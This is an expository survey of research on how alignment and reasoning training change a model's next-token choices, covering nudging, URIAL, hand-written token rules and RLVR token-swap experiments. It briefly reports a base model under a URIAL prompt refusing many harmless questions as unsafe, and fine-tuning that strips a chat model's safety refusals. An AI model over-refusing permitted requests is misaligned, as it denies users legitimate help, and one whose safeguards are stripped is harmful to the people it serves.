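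When the correction learned from the 7B pair was applied to the 13B base model, harmful answers fell from 0.80 to 0.00 and TruthfulQA rose from 0.23 to 0.55. GSM8K accuracy rose from 0.066 to 0.168, compared with 0.226 for a correction made for the 13B model. Much of what the correction captures must therefore be a general pattern of replacing some words with others, which doesn't depend on the details of one model. Nudging relies on a similar transfer, but its small aligned model supplies words directly.

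The same correction could also restore lost refusals. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on a small dataset known to undo its safety training, after which 96% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful. The correction reduced this share to 8%, while accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by only one percentage point. With the URIAL prompt, 93% of the answers were still harmful. Instructions and examples in a prompt seem easy to override once fine-tuning has made the model likely to comply, whereas the correction acts on the scores of every token.

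Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and wrote the correction by hand. They multiplied the base model's probability for each token by a probability from a simple set of rules, then rescaled the products to sum to 1:

$$P(v \mid x_t) \propto P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x_t)\, P_{\text{rules}}(v \mid x_t).$$

The rules slowly raise the probability of ending the answer, penalize repetition, and change the probabilities of fifteen words by a fixed amount. With these rules, a base model follows instructions, though less well than a model fine-tuned to do so. The first two rules address well-known faults of base models, running on after the answer and repeating themselves. The repetition rule resembles the penalty in URIAL's decoding settings.

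Hewitt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on responses alone, without the instructions, teaches it to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues got a similar effect from prompts that contained answers but no questions. Both results suggest that a base model already connects requests with suitable answers and mainly needs to become more likely to answer. The simple rules, however, change the same fifteen words by the same amount whatever the user asks, so they can't make a model refuse a harmful request and help with a harmless one.

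## Nudging: a small aligned model steps in where the base model is uncertain

Nudging responds to the answer as it is written, unlike URIAL's prompt or Hewitt and colleagues' rules. A large base model writes most of the text, and a small aligned model supplies the next word wherever the base model is uncertain. Fei and colleagues, who presented the method at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025, wanted to save developers the computing time needed to align every large model separately. They note, for example, that the RLHF stage of Tülu 3 405B took 11,776 hours of computing time on Nvidia's H100 chips.

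Such a method has to know where to step in and what to insert. Fei and colleagues measured both before they built it.

### Where to step in

They replayed the answers of three large aligned models through the matching base models, Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI). The answers were to 200 questions from each of GSM8K, MMLU and just-eval-instruct. At every position they recorded where the aligned model's token ranked among the base model's predictions and the probability the base model gave its own top token.

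The probability the base model gives its top token predicts disagreement well. On GSM8K, when Llama 2 70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1, the chat model chose a different token more than 90% of the time. Disagreements became rarer as the probability rose. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of the positions where the models disagreed, while only 11% of all positions fell below it. The threshold is useful in practice because applying it requires only the base model's probabilities, without a large aligned model to compare against.

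These figures don't show how many of the flagged positions needed help. Suppose 6% of all positions are shifted, which is within the range Lin and colleagues found for smaller chat models. Catching 80% of them would account for about 5 flagged positions in every 100 tokens. At the other 6, the aligned model's token would already be among the base model's top three, so the small model would be replacing a choice that was probably fine.

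Fei and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that base models have not trained on alignment data, so they are less certain about the tokens that alignment favours. There may also be a simpler reason. When a model spreads its probability over many tokens, a slight change to its weights can change which token is most likely, so almost any further training would cause disagreements at these positions. A model can be uncertain wherever an answer could go several ways, and only some of those choices relate to alignment.

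The base model's uncertainty seems to be a better guide than token position for deciding when to intervene. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), which steers a base model with a model that scores partial answers, compared several rules for this decision. Rules based on position worked only partly, while entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, was the most reliable signal across different alignment goals.

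### What to insert

Ideally, the large aligned model would supply the token, but nudging is meant to avoid training that model. Fei and colleagues therefore tested whether a small aligned model could take its place. At the shifted positions, they counted how often the large aligned model's token was among the small aligned model's three most likely tokens.

| Small and large aligned models | GSM8K | MMLU | just-eval-instruct |
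|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B and 70B | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 2 instruct, 2B and 27B | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo instruct, 1B and 7B | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

Fei and colleagues conclude that aligned models of different sizes usually have similar distributions at these positions. That holds for Llama 2 and Gemma 2, especially in mathematics, but the OLMo figures are below half on every task. The count is also lenient, because it includes tokens the small model ranks second or third, while nudging inserts only its first choice.

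But a mismatch can be harmless. If the large model would write "Certainly" and the small one "Sure", the count records a disagreement, although both words open a helpful reply. The table doesn't show which mismatches are like this and which make the answer worse, so the finished answers have to be compared.

### The algorithm

Let $x_t$ be the question and the answer so far, which both models have helped to write. The small model steps in when

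$$\max_v P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x_t) < \gamma,$$

where γ is the uncertainty threshold. One round goes as follows:

1. The base model proposes the next tokens of the answer, up to 16 at a time.
2. The software looks for the first position in this proposal where the base model's top token has a probability below γ. It keeps the tokens before that position and discards the rest. If there is no such position, it keeps the whole proposal and returns to step 1.
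3. The small aligned model reads the question and the answer so far, in its own chat template, and writes up to 16 tokens.
4. If the small model reaches its end marker within those tokens, the software adds all of them to the answer and stops.
5. Otherwise, the software adds only the small model's first word, up to the next space, and returns to step 1.

An answer also stops at 512 tokens. To limit repetition, the software discards a long stretch of base model text if the same stretch is already in the answer, and ends the answer if the small model supplies the same word three rounds in a row.

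The method inserts whole words because single tokens caused errors. On GSM8K, the small Llama 2 model usually opened with "Sure", and the base model then added "ly" to make "Surely", which tended to lead to worse answers. Whole words also let models with different vocabularies work together.

The lookahead in steps 3 and 4 is meant to stop the model from running on after an answer. It applies only where the base model is uncertain, and it doesn't always work. In one of the paper's examples, nudged Llama 2 70B answers an MMLU chemistry question correctly, then goes through all the options again under a new heading and adds a note.

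### The basketball problem

Fei and colleagues illustrate the method with an arithmetic word problem. Thirty-nine girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, and 26 get called back. How many didn't make the cut? The answer is 43 − 26 = 17. The prompt includes an instruction to reason through the problem, but Llama 2 70B on its own begins "Answer: 21 students".

With Llama-2-13b-chat as the small model, the answer begins with "Sure, I'd love to help you with that" and ends with 17. The table shows the main steps at γ = 0.4. The words come from the paper's example, but the base model's top tokens at the uncertain positions and all the probabilities are invented.

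| Answer so far | Base model's top token | Probability | Next text | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Answer | 0.28 | Sure, | small model |
| Sure, | I | 0.36 | I'd | small model |
| Sure, I'd | love | 0.55 | love to help you with that. | base model |
| … | The | 0.19 | So, | small model |
| … So, | the | 0.31 | let's | small model |
| … So, let's | start | 0.47 | start with the | base model |
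| … the answer to the question is | 17 | 0.93 | 17 | base model |

In the first row, the base model would have chosen "Answer" and then had to give the number as the next token, doing the whole calculation without writing any steps. "Let's" makes an explanation likely, and the base model can then use each step it writes to predict the next one.

The four inserted words contain no information about basketball or arithmetic. The base model supplied the number, so it evidently had the ability to find it. But the inserted words changed how the base model solved the problem, not just how polite the answer was.

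### Results on three model families

Fei and colleagues tested nudging on eleven benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge, using up to 1,000 questions from each. Each model received the question and a short instruction but no worked examples. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Family | Large base model | Small aligned model | Nudging with both | Large aligned model |
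|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In every family, the combination did much better than either model alone. It did about as well as the large aligned model for Llama 2 and OLMo, and somewhat worse for Gemma 2. Fei and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the other two because these gave the best results, so the scores are slightly inflated.

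The results vary widely between tasks. Nudged Llama 2 trails the chat model on six of the eleven benchmarks, by as much as 11 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Its average is higher mainly because of a puzzle about a coin that several people may or may not turn over. Llama-2-70b-chat scores 38.3 because it tends to reply that the coin has a 50% chance of landing on tails. Nudging scores 57.4, not far above chance. Without the coin puzzle, the chat model averages 58.6 and nudging 57.9.

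The OLMo result likewise depends on a single benchmark, the arithmetic problems of MultiArith, where nudging scores 71.1 and the aligned model 32.8. Without it, the aligned model leads on average, 39.8 to 37.8. With Gemma 2, nudging trails on nine of the eleven benchmarks and by 4.1 points on average, or 7.7 without the coin puzzle. "Comparable" describes the Llama 2 and OLMo results fairly but somewhat overstates nudging's performance with Gemma 2.

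On some tasks, the two models do far better together than either does alone. One task is to join the last letters of several words. The Gemma 2 27B base model solves 6.7% of these problems and the 2-billion-parameter aligned model solves 4.7%, but with nudging they solve 86%, more than the large aligned model's 82%. On MultiArith, the OLMo base model and its small aligned model score about 35 each alone and 71.1 together. In these cases, each model evidently has something that the other lacks.

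On the open-ended requests in just-eval-instruct, GPT-4o rated nudged answers about as highly as those of the large aligned models, and much safer than those of the base models. On a smaller sample of the benchmarks, nudging also outscored both averaging the two models' probabilities at every token and proxy tuning, which rescales the large model's probabilities with a pair of small models. For Llama 2, nudging scored 58.0, proxy tuning 53.2 and averaging 48.0.

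### Nudging compared with URIAL

Fei and colleagues also gave the large base models the URIAL prompt with its three examples. On the eleven benchmarks, the prompted models scored 46.6 for Llama 2, 59.8 for Gemma 2 and 16.2 for OLMo, 10 to 25 points behind nudging. On open-ended requests, URIAL scored slightly higher than nudging for Llama 2 (4.39 against 4.24 out of 5) and Gemma 2 (4.45 against 4.41), and slightly lower for OLMo.

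Much of the benchmark gap comes from a few tasks where the prompt works poorly. For Llama 2, the coin puzzle and the last-letter task account for about 7 of the 11 points. OLMo with URIAL refused many harmless questions as unsafe, perhaps because two of the prompt's three examples deal with dangerous or sensitive requests. OLMo also scored zero on the coin puzzle with this prompt.

URIAL does better than nudging on general knowledge, though. Llama 2 with URIAL scored 63.9 on MMLU, compared with 57.4 for nudging, and 81.2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 75.9. Gemma 2 with URIAL also beat nudging on both benchmarks. So URIAL is better where the base model mainly has to recall a fact. Nudging seems to help most where the answer needs a particular procedure that URIAL's three general-purpose examples don't demonstrate.

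### What the base model could already do

The base models' scores in these experiments are low partly because the models often failed to answer. When asked how many apples a chef had used, Gemma 2 27B wrote "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and went on counting to step 86 with no text in between. When given a multiple-choice question about which of four people is an entrepreneur, it extended the list of options with Richard Branson, Steve Jobs and dozens of others instead of answering. The scoring also lowered the mathematics results, because Fei and colleagues took the last number in the response as the answer. A base model that solved the problem and then invented another one would usually get no credit.

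A gain over such a score therefore mixes two effects, getting the model to answer and making its answers better. Worked examples in the prompt help separate them. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the same base models on GSM8K with four such examples. The table shows its results next to the scores from the nudging paper.

| GSM8K, % correct | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 70B |
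|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 6.7 | 39.7 |
| Small aligned model alone | 63.8 | 73.3 |
| Base model with URIAL | 70.2 | not reported |
| Base model with nudging | 74.6 | 68.5 |
| Base model with four solved problems | 82.6 | 82.2 |
| Large aligned model, question only | 85.4 | 82.8 |

The test samples and prompts differ between the two papers, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the main pattern is clear. Gemma 2 27B could already solve 82.6% of these problems when it saw a few examples, and nudging brought out most of that ability but not all of it. Nudging looks like a huge improvement over the score of 6.7%, but it gets the base model to do what it already does with a few examples.

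This weakens the case that nudging adds new ability but strengthens the claim it was meant to support. With solved problems in the prompt, both base models come within three points of their aligned versions, so alignment added little to their skill at school mathematics. The test needs repeating on harder tasks before one can say this of alignment in general. Nudging also has a practical advantage that the table doesn't show, which is that nobody has to write examples for each new kind of question.

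### How much the small model contributes

Fei and colleagues found that the small model supplied about 10% of the output tokens in most of their experiments. For Gemma 2, about 5% was enough to reach 93% of the large aligned model's performance. Most of the inserted words were formatting or transitions, such as "Great", "1.", "In" and "Here". The researchers conclude that alignment changes behaviour at only a small subset of tokens, and that the skills learned in pretraining are largely separable from those learned in alignment.

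The 10% figure makes the small model's contribution look smaller than it is. The small model decides exactly those positions where the base model had several plausible ways to go on. Information theory offers a way to weigh them. A token to which the base model gives probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an unlikely token settles more than a predictable one. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the base model gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the 10 inserted ones and 0.95 to each of the other 90. The inserted tokens then carry about 33 bits and all the others together about 7. One token in ten would account for more than 80% of what distinguishes this answer from others that the base model might have written. (The probabilities are invented, but under greedy decoding with γ = 0.4, every inserted first token carries at least 1.3 bits.)

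A choice between continuations is not the same thing as knowledge, however, and the claim about separability is mainly about knowledge. Experiments with different partners test this more directly. Fei and colleagues paired Gemma 2 27B with aligned models from other families:

| Model that nudges Gemma 2 27B | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, nudging | MMLU, alone | MMLU, nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b-it | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
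| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

On MMLU, the choice of nudging model hardly matters, as one would expect if the facts come from the base model and the nudging model only gets it to answer. Nudging with Llama-2-7b-chat also scores higher than the 57.4 of Llama-2-70b-chat, so an old, small aligned model can make a newer base model more useful than the best aligned model of the older family.

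With the same base model, the GSM8K score ranges from 43.3 to 74.6 depending on the small aligned model, and small models that score higher on their own also give higher combined scores. The range would probably be smaller if the small models supplied only tone and layout. They may be contributing some mathematical skill, for example by choosing which quantity to work out next. But a model that reliably sets out its steps would also score higher on its own, so these results can't distinguish skill from good habits.

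Within the Gemma 2 family, replacing the smallest aligned model with larger ones while keeping the base model fixed brought only marginal gains on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Enlarging the base model while keeping the aligned model fixed brought substantial gains. Fei and colleagues take this as further evidence that the core abilities come from pretraining.

The result for larger base models is weak evidence, because larger models do better at nearly everything. The result for larger partners is more interesting. If a stronger partner cannot close the 10.8-point gap to Gemma-2-27b-it on GSM8K, part of that gap probably comes from positions where the base model is confident, so nudging never steps in. Alignment training can also change confident predictions, and a rule based on uncertainty misses those changes.

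### Threshold and running cost

As the threshold γ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of tokens inserted by the small model grows slowly. Results were strong between 0.2 and 0.5 for all three model families, and Fei and colleagues recommend 0.3 or 0.4. At 0 the base model would write everything, and near 1 the small model would write almost everything. Open-ended requests seem to need slightly more nudging, since Fei and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.4 for Gemma 2 and 0.5 for OLMo on just-eval-instruct.

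Nudging is cheap to run if both models store their computations for the text so far. Llama 2 70B with Llama-2-7b-chat then produces text at 0.87 times the speed of the base model alone, an extra cost of about 15%. Users who reach the models through an online service, without such storage, pay more because the base model proposes 16 tokens at a time and the software discards everything after the first uncertain one. If the small model writes a share $r$ of the final tokens and each proposal has $L$ tokens, the discarded share of the base model's output is at most

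$$\frac{L}{1/r + L - 1}.$$

On just-eval-instruct, the small Llama 2 model generated 15.7% of the tokens. With $L = 16$, the bound is 74.9%, and the measured share was 73.3%. For Gemma 2, 5.5% of the tokens were inserted and the measured share was 47.5%. Even so, nudging took 286 seconds for 100 GSM8K problems in this set-up, compared with 3,026 seconds for averaging and 5,330 for proxy tuning. The other two methods are slower because they call the large model separately for every token.

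### Where nudging fails

In an appendix, Fei and colleagues describe an instruction that all three model families failed to follow: write a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Llama 2 70B alone attempted this with words such as "young", "yummy" and "yodeling", but got stuck repeating them. With nudging, it wrote a polite introduction and then "You are a helpful assistant", which it seems to have copied from the prompt. Gemma 2 gave the same sentence with no introduction.

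OLMo failed in another way. The base model was uncertain at every token, so the small model wrote the whole reply, "Yay! You've completed you're task with delight." The small model couldn't follow the instruction alone. Nudging assumes that the small model's tokens are better wherever the base model is uncertain. On an unusual request, though, the base model may be uncertain because the request is hard, and the small model is then likely to do even worse. This is a single example, and the paper presents it as preliminary.

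The Llama 3 results are a more serious problem for the argument that nudging shows alignment is superficial. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct nudged Llama 3 70B, the pair did better than the base model on most benchmarks but often worse than the small model alone. The small model scored 73.3 on GSM8K and 78.0 on SVAMP, both sets of math word problems, while the pair scored 68.5 and 70.3. Nudging also lowered the base model's score on ARC-Challenge, from 89.6 to 84.3, and on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, from 63.5 to 57.9.

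Fei and colleagues point out that Meta trained the aligned Llama 3 models specifically to improve their mathematics, coding and reasoning. On the competition problems in MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 51.9 without examples in the prompt, while the base model almost nine times its size scores 41.4 with examples. Here alignment training added an ability, or at least made reliable one that prompting did not bring out.

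That explanation fits MATH but not GSM8K. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B scores 82.2 with four solved problems in its prompt, well above the 73.3 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so nudging failed to use the base model's greater ability. One possible reason is that frequent short interventions interrupt reasoning that the base model would have completed on its own, but nobody seems to have tested this.

These scores can depend heavily on answer format. On the last-letter task, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored only 2.7, compared with 42.0 for the nudged model, because it gave the letters in capitals and the scoring counted this as wrong. When Fei and colleagues ignored capitalization, the Instruct model's score rose to 94. Part of the apparent gain from nudging on such tasks may therefore reflect which model happened to match the expected format.

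### Tests on newer models

In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) independently tested nudging on newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They used small aligned models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to nudge base models with 8 or 9 billion. On 100 problems from GSM8K, the base models scored 0.11 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.32 (Gemma 2 9B) alone. Nudging raised these scores to between 0.27 and 0.67, depending on the pair. The aligned versions of the two base models scored 0.87 and 0.86, about 20 points above the best nudged pair.

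Across six benchmarks, some pairs of base and small models beat the base model alone and others did worse. Gan and colleagues found that pairs with more insertions tended to score lower, and that scores were generally worse when the small model wrote more than about 20% of the tokens. Llama 3.1 8B nudged by a small Qwen model, for instance, scored only 0.27 on GSM8K. They think errors compound because a poor word from the small model at a difficult point makes the text stranger, which makes the base model less certain, so the small model steps in more often.

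The correlation could also arise because hard questions produce both uncertainty and wrong answers. When Gan and colleagues blocked further insertions once these exceeded 15% of the tokens, scores fell for all four pairs they report, in one case from 0.67 to 0.58. The number of insertions is therefore a warning sign of poor performance, not its cause. A developer could measure it on a few questions before choosing an aligned model to pair with a base model.

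They then replaced the all-or-nothing choice with a mixture of both models' probabilities. The small model's weight is roughly

$$\alpha = \frac{\hat p_{\text{small}}}{\hat p_{\text{base}} + \hat p_{\text{small}}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability each model gives to its top token, plus a small bonus if the base model also finds the small model's choice plausible. If the base model's top token has 0.3 and the small model's has 0.9, the small model gets a weight of about 0.75. On samples of 100 questions this improved some weak pairs, such as one from 0.27 to 0.31 on GSM8K. On the full GSM8K test set, the three pairs they checked scored exactly the same with and without it, to two decimal places. Weighting by confidence evidently doesn't help much if the small model is confidently wrong.

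*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the reliability of the small model in a different system, in which a model with 4 million parameters accepts or rejects each token that a base model proposes. The small model's entropy was close to the maximum at most tokens, so it was nearly undecided. When it acted only if it was confident and the token was a fairly rare word, it skipped about half of the steps, and the answers scored better on average, for both safety and general requests, than when it checked every token.

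Their system ignores common words such as "the" and "of" on the grounds that they have little effect on safety, but nudging works largely by inserting common words, such as "So" and "let's". Both choices can make sense, because a filter that blocks harmful text needs to catch words that name dangerous things, while nudging needs words that start an explanation.

### Openings and variety

Other follow-ups use nudging to study what the inserted words do. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found that most insertions came early in the answer. The insertions also narrowed the range of plausible continuations, bringing it closer to an aligned model's. This agrees with the replay experiments, where the base model followed the aligned model's text more closely as the answer went on.

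If most of the help comes early, the small model may only need to write the opening. In a method by Song and colleagues, a small aligned model starts the answer, and the large base model takes over once it assigns an average probability of at least 0.8 to a window of six recent draft tokens. With Llama 3 70B as the base model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 2.2% to 20.9%, compared with 6.4% for URIAL. Accuracy on GSM8K with four solved problems in the prompt stayed at 82.2%, so the opening made no difference where the examples had already shown the model what to do.

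They also varied how early the base model took over. A stricter condition, which left more of the text to the small model, greatly improved the AlpacaEval results and barely affected GSM8K. An aligned opening is therefore enough for school mathematics, but a response scores better on human-style preferences when the small model writes more than the first few words. Their small model had extra training on preference data, which may explain some of the AlpacaEval gain.

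Uncertain positions are also where a base model's answers differ from one run to the next. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per prompt on a set of open-ended prompts. The base Llama 3 8B gave an average of 8.1 distinct answers and its aligned version gave 2.6, but a scoring model rated the aligned answers far higher (7.6 against 1.3). They built a method that switches between the two models token by token to recover some of the variety.

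One of Wang and colleagues' rules is almost the reverse of nudging. The base model writes the token when its top probability is below a threshold, and the aligned model writes it otherwise. For example, a base model asked to suggest a summer destination in the United States is uncertain because there are many good answers. Nudging would hand that choice to the small aligned model, which is likely to name the same place nearly every time. Wang and colleagues' better-performing rules combine a probability test with a check on the kind of word, for example by leaving function words to the aligned model. They report a 21.3% joint improvement in variety and quality over the strongest earlier methods.

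## What reasoning training shifts, and experiments that swap a few tokens

Training a model to reason can change its abilities far more visibly than training it to chat. Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, solves about 8% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. One reasoning model built on it solves about 45%. Meng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the two models' next-token distributions at every token of the reasoning model's answers and found them almost identical at more than 83% of positions.

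### Two reinforcement-learning methods

That reasoning model's developers trained it with DAPO, an RLVR method. Meng and colleagues also studied SimpleRL, a model built on the same base with GRPO, the method DAPO derives from. Each model answered every AIME problem 32 times. For SimpleRL, the JS divergence from the base model was near zero at over 98% of positions. SimpleRL also gained less from training than the DAPO model and was right about 25% of the time.

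In both methods, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). The score of answer $i$ compares its mark $R_i$ with the marks of the whole group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's score, so training raises the probability of all the tokens in right answers and lowers it for all the tokens in wrong ones.

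A limit keeps any single round of training from moving a token too far. Let $r$ be the token's new probability divided by its old one. Training raises

$$\min\big(r\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big),$$

where "clip" holds $r$ between the two bounds. For a token in a right answer, raising $r$ above $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ brings no further benefit. GRPO usually also has a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. DAPO drops the penalty and raises the upper bound, so it allows larger changes, which probably explains why it altered more positions than SimpleRL did.

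Meng and colleagues tested the bound separately by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO at two settings of $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$. The stricter setting, 0.2, changed fewer positions than 0.28, but its largest changes were bigger.

The changes are probably sparse because the model writes its own training text. Most tokens in that text are ones it already considered likely, and likely tokens get small gradients. When the model samples a token to which it gives probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to $\hat A_i(1-p)$, where $\hat A_i$ is the answer's score. With a score of 1.73, a token at probability 0.99 gets a gradient of about 0.02, and a token at 0.5 gets about 0.87. Where a choice of token doesn't affect whether the answer is right, the gradients from right and wrong answers also tend to cancel. The reward doesn't single out the important tokens, since every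 token in an answer gets the same score.

The measurements fit this account, since the base model was already confident at most of the positions that barely changed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the divergence also grew fastest at the positions where it was already largest. The set of strongly changed positions became more like the final set, slowly at first and then quickly near the end of training.

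### Supervised fine-tuning changes more positions

Meng and colleagues also examined a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with supervised fine-tuning. It had many more strongly changed positions than the DAPO model, and its divergence from the base model stayed elevated throughout an answer. This would be expected if training pushes harder on tokens the model finds unlikely, because supervised fine-tuning uses text the model didn't write, which contains more of those tokens than its own output does.

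The base-rank counts in *The Imitation Game* show the same contrast. After GRPO, 95.1% of positions were unshifted, compared with 78.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Nearly all the remaining positions after GRPO were marginal, and only 0.2% were shifted.

These GRPO figures agree surprisingly well with those for SimpleRL, even though one study counts ranks and the other measures divergence. SimpleRL noticeably changed under 2% of positions (those with a JS divergence above 0.1), and at over 90% of these, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three. Shifted positions should therefore make up less than 10% of 2%, or under 0.2% of the total, ignoring the rare positions where the rank is high but the divergence is small. DAPO changed up to 17% of positions, and over 80% of its top tokens there were in the base model's top three, so the same reasoning gives an upper limit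 of roughly 3%.

*The Imitation Game* started its experiments from three models that already followed instructions, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and a reasoning model from DeepSeek, so it does not quite compare a base model with a reasoning model. "Unshifted" here means that the extra training left the top token the same, and the count leaves out changes from earlier alignment.

The supervised version also received more training, with about 1,500 steps at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The GRPO version had 190 steps at 1 × 10⁻⁶, with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Some of the gap between 78.9% and 95.1% may therefore come from GRPO's lighter training. Still, GRPO raised the average mathematics score at least as much as fine-tuning did on all three starting models. For the smallest, Qwen3-4B, the average went from 64.2 to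 69.0 with GRPO and to 65.0 with fine-tuning.

The two methods also shifted different words. Fine-tuning shifted words such as "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid", which echo the wording of the training problems, many of them adapted from programming contests. GRPO shifted words such as "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have shifted words used in calculations, while fine-tuning also taught the model to sound like its examples. However, the GRPO list comes from only one position in 500, and a word like "sum" is common in any set of mathematics answers.

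### Which tokens change, and where

Meng and colleagues found no distinct set of reasoning words either. The tokens that DAPO changed most often include common function words, reasoning terms and parts of equations, while digits and operators mostly stayed the same. "The" is one of the most frequent tokens at strongly changed positions, yet the two models agree closely nearly everywhere it occurs. A common word can mark an important choice in some sentences, such as which quantity to work out next, and matter little in others.

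On average, the divergence in both RLVR models was highest near the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. Meng and colleagues connect the high divergence at the start with choices about how to approach the problem, and the rise at the end with formatting the answer and stopping. Individual answers were much less regular, with large changes scattered throughout.

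Shen and colleagues also found that disagreement comes early, but they measured it on text written by the base model. In their main comparison, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B scored solutions written by the much smaller base model Qwen3-0.6B. About 8% of the tokens accounted for the salient disagreement. The 1% of tokens with the highest scores appeared most often about one-twentieth of the way through a solution, and after the first fifth they were no more common than expected by chance.

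Shen and colleagues used a simple classifier to label tokens as planning (roughly, words that set out what to do next) or execution (words that carry it out). Planning tokens made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14.1% of the 1% with the highest disagreement. Still, about six in seven of those high-disagreement tokens were not planning tokens.

Some of the early concentration may come from how base models fail. In one of their examples, Qwen3-0.6B finishes a solution, starts again and then repeats itself indefinitely. Any competent model predicts repeated text well, so the models would disagree little there. If the loop is long, the disputed tokens would fall mostly in the early part of the text.

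The results differ when a reasoning model writes the text. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote the answers, and three 1.5-billion-parameter models read them: a base model, an instruction-following model and a reasoning model. The figures below are the share of positions where the reader's top token differed from the writer's.

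The base and instruction-following models' disagreement with the reasoning model fell to about 20% early in the answer, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Chat models differ in that the base model predicts them better and better as their answers go on. The paper traces the rise to phrases the reasoning model keeps adding at the start of sentences, such as "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively". Within a sentence, disagreement dropped from about 40% at the first token to about 15% a few tokens later.

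The 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers was more than twenty times the size of the models reading them, so some disagreement could simply reflect the larger model's greater knowledge. The small reasoning model provides a check because it is as small as the other two readers. Its disagreement with the 32-billion-parameter model was low throughout, so most of the difference along the answer must come from reasoning training and not from size.

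That result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it seems, however, because both reasoning models in this comparison were distilled, meaning they were fine-tuned on chains of reasoning that a stronger model wrote. The persistent disagreement matches the raised divergence that Meng and colleagues saw after supervised fine-tuning, whereas the RLVR models they tested show only the slight rise at the end. A model that learned by imitation to begin sentences with "Wait" will keep producing tokens that a base model rates as unlikely throughout its response.

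The paper proposes a method called FoReaL-Decoding, which uses the sentence pattern to save computing time. The large reasoning model writes the first few tokens of a sentence, and the small model takes over once both models have ranked the same token first several times in a row. A random draw decides which sentences the large model starts. On four sets of mathematics and science questions, this cut the estimated computation by 30% to 50% and kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance.

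### Swapping tokens between the base and trained models

Counting changed tokens can't show whether those tokens cause the gain in accuracy. Meng and colleagues tested this by letting one model write and replacing some of its tokens with the other's. Let $P_{\text{main}}$ be the distribution of the model that writes by default and $P_{\text{other}}$ that of the model that steps in. At each position, the next token comes from

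$$P_{\text{mix}}(v \mid x_t) = \begin{cases} P_{\text{other}}(v \mid x_t) & \text{if } D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{main}} \,\|\, P_{\text{other}}) > \varepsilon, \\ P_{\text{main}}(v \mid x_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

After each swapped token, the main model continued from the altered text. In the forward experiment, the base model was the main model and the RLVR model supplied the swapped tokens. The reverse experiment switched these roles. The researchers also capped the number of swaps to see how accuracy changed with each additional one. After reaching the cap, the main model finished the answer alone.

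The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that the swaps changed, not counting cases where both models chose the same token.

| Test | RLVR model | Tokens swapped in | Number changed | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RLVR into base text | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | base into RLVR text | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
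| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RLVR into base text | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | base into RLVR text | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RLVR into base text | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | base into RLVR text | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RLVR into base text | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
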